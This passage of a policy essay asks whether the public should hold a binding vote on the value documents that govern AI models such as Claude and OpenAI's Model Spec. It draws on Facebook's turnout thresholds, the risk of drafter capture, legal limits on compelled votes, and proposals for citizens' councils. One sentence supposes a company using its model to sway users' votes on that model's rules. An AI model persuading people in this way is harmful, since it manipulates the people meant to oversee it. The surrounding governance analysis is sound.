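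When turnout was low, the company made the decision and the old text did not stay in force by default, so opponents had to get tens or hundreds of millions of people to vote before their votes counted. A turnout threshold can even reward people for not voting. Suppose a service has 100 million users and a 30 percent threshold, and 20 million users oppose a change while 15 million support it. If they all vote, turnout is 35 percent and the change fails. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is only 20 percent and the company can go ahead.

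Facebook argued that the system had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and campaigners had indeed encouraged people to paste in identical comments to pass the 7,000 mark. Turnout may have been low because most users were content with the rules. But the 2012 polls were also open for only about a week, the documents were long, and anyone who knew about the turnout threshold could see that voting was unlikely to achieve anything. The three votes are therefore weak evidence of how many people would take part in a vote that a company had to obey.

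### Is there evidence of captured drafters?

None of these cases contains public proof that an outside party captured a drafter. Frazier warns of capture only as a risk. Unequal access to the drafters is documented in the European dispute, and it makes influence easier, but it does not show that any chair served a company's aims.

The companies discuss their own interests openly, so those are much better documented. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that a wiser civilization would probably develop AI under less commercial pressure. One of the three stated goals behind OpenAI's Model Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate". OpenAI also promises in the Spec to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. Readers can hold a company to such a promise, but they have to trust its account of why the drafters chose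 one wording over another.

The lack of proof of capture is only mildly reassuring, since outsiders rarely see early drafts or the messages between drafters. The emails about the NSA's random-number method, for example, took about ten years to become public. OpenAI publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, so anyone can see what changed, but a record of who asked for each change would be more useful for detecting capture.

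### Should the public have a binding say?

Supporters of a binding vote can cite OpenAI's own statement that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. A company that only consults people can accept the suggestions it likes and ignore those that would cost it money. If it needed their consent, it would have to explain its choices in terms they could accept. A binding vote would also make it less useful to win over the drafters, at least on clauses that voters understood and cared about.

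The usual argument against public approval is that experts know more. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the model could not carry out some of the public's suggestions, and others were odd, such as that AI should be an ordained minister. Voters may also miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a system. Yet Anthropic's experts had given accessibility little attention until members of the public raised it. The experiment supports letting experts explain what a rule would do more than it supports letting them decide alone what the rule should aim for.

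Speed is a harder problem, because a company that found a dangerous gap in its rules could not wait for a referendum. OpenAI writes its Spec for the next few months, whereas the French climate convention took nine months to produce its proposals. The company could put its main principles to a vote every year or two and change the details in between, subject to a later vote, but it would then be tempted to classify awkward questions as details.

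Someone would also have to decide who may vote. The 2023 sample was American, and OpenAI's participants had to read English, but people in many other countries use the same models. A vote limited to users would exclude people who are affected by a model but don't use it, such as job applicants whose letters an employer sorts with it. A majority could also vote for rules that treat a minority badly. The formula used in 2023 guards against this by requiring broad support in every group, but it leaves contested questions open. And since AI systems can persuade people in conversation, a company might use its model to influence people's votes on that model.

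Defenders of the present system can add that people who dislike one company's values can use another company's model. This competition gives companies a reason to listen to users, but it works less well for someone whose bank or employer chose the model, and it helps only if rival companies offer different values.

In the United States, a law that forced companies to hold binding votes might also violate their freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A company could argue that choosing its model's values is at least as expressive. But the law is unsettled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in the same case that the protection might be weaker where AI makes the decisions. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge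 in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A detailed value document might strengthen a company's claim, because it records choices that people made. A company could still choose to hold a binding vote, as Facebook did.

Several proposals would give the work to a public council instead of holding a mass vote. In 2021 the researcher Aviv Ovadya suggested that technology platforms hand contentious policy decisions to groups of people chosen by lot. In 2024 the law professor Gilad Abiri proposed that citizens deliberate on a legally binding public constitution for AI and that specialized courts develop its meaning through cases. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI.

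Like a citizens' assembly, such a council would depend on its staff and experts, and if the company supplied them, the company would keep much of its present influence. The council would also need access to the training. The researchers in 2023 doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from the method's inventors, so a council would probably depend on the developer to put its constitution into effect and on independent testers to check whether the developer had done so.
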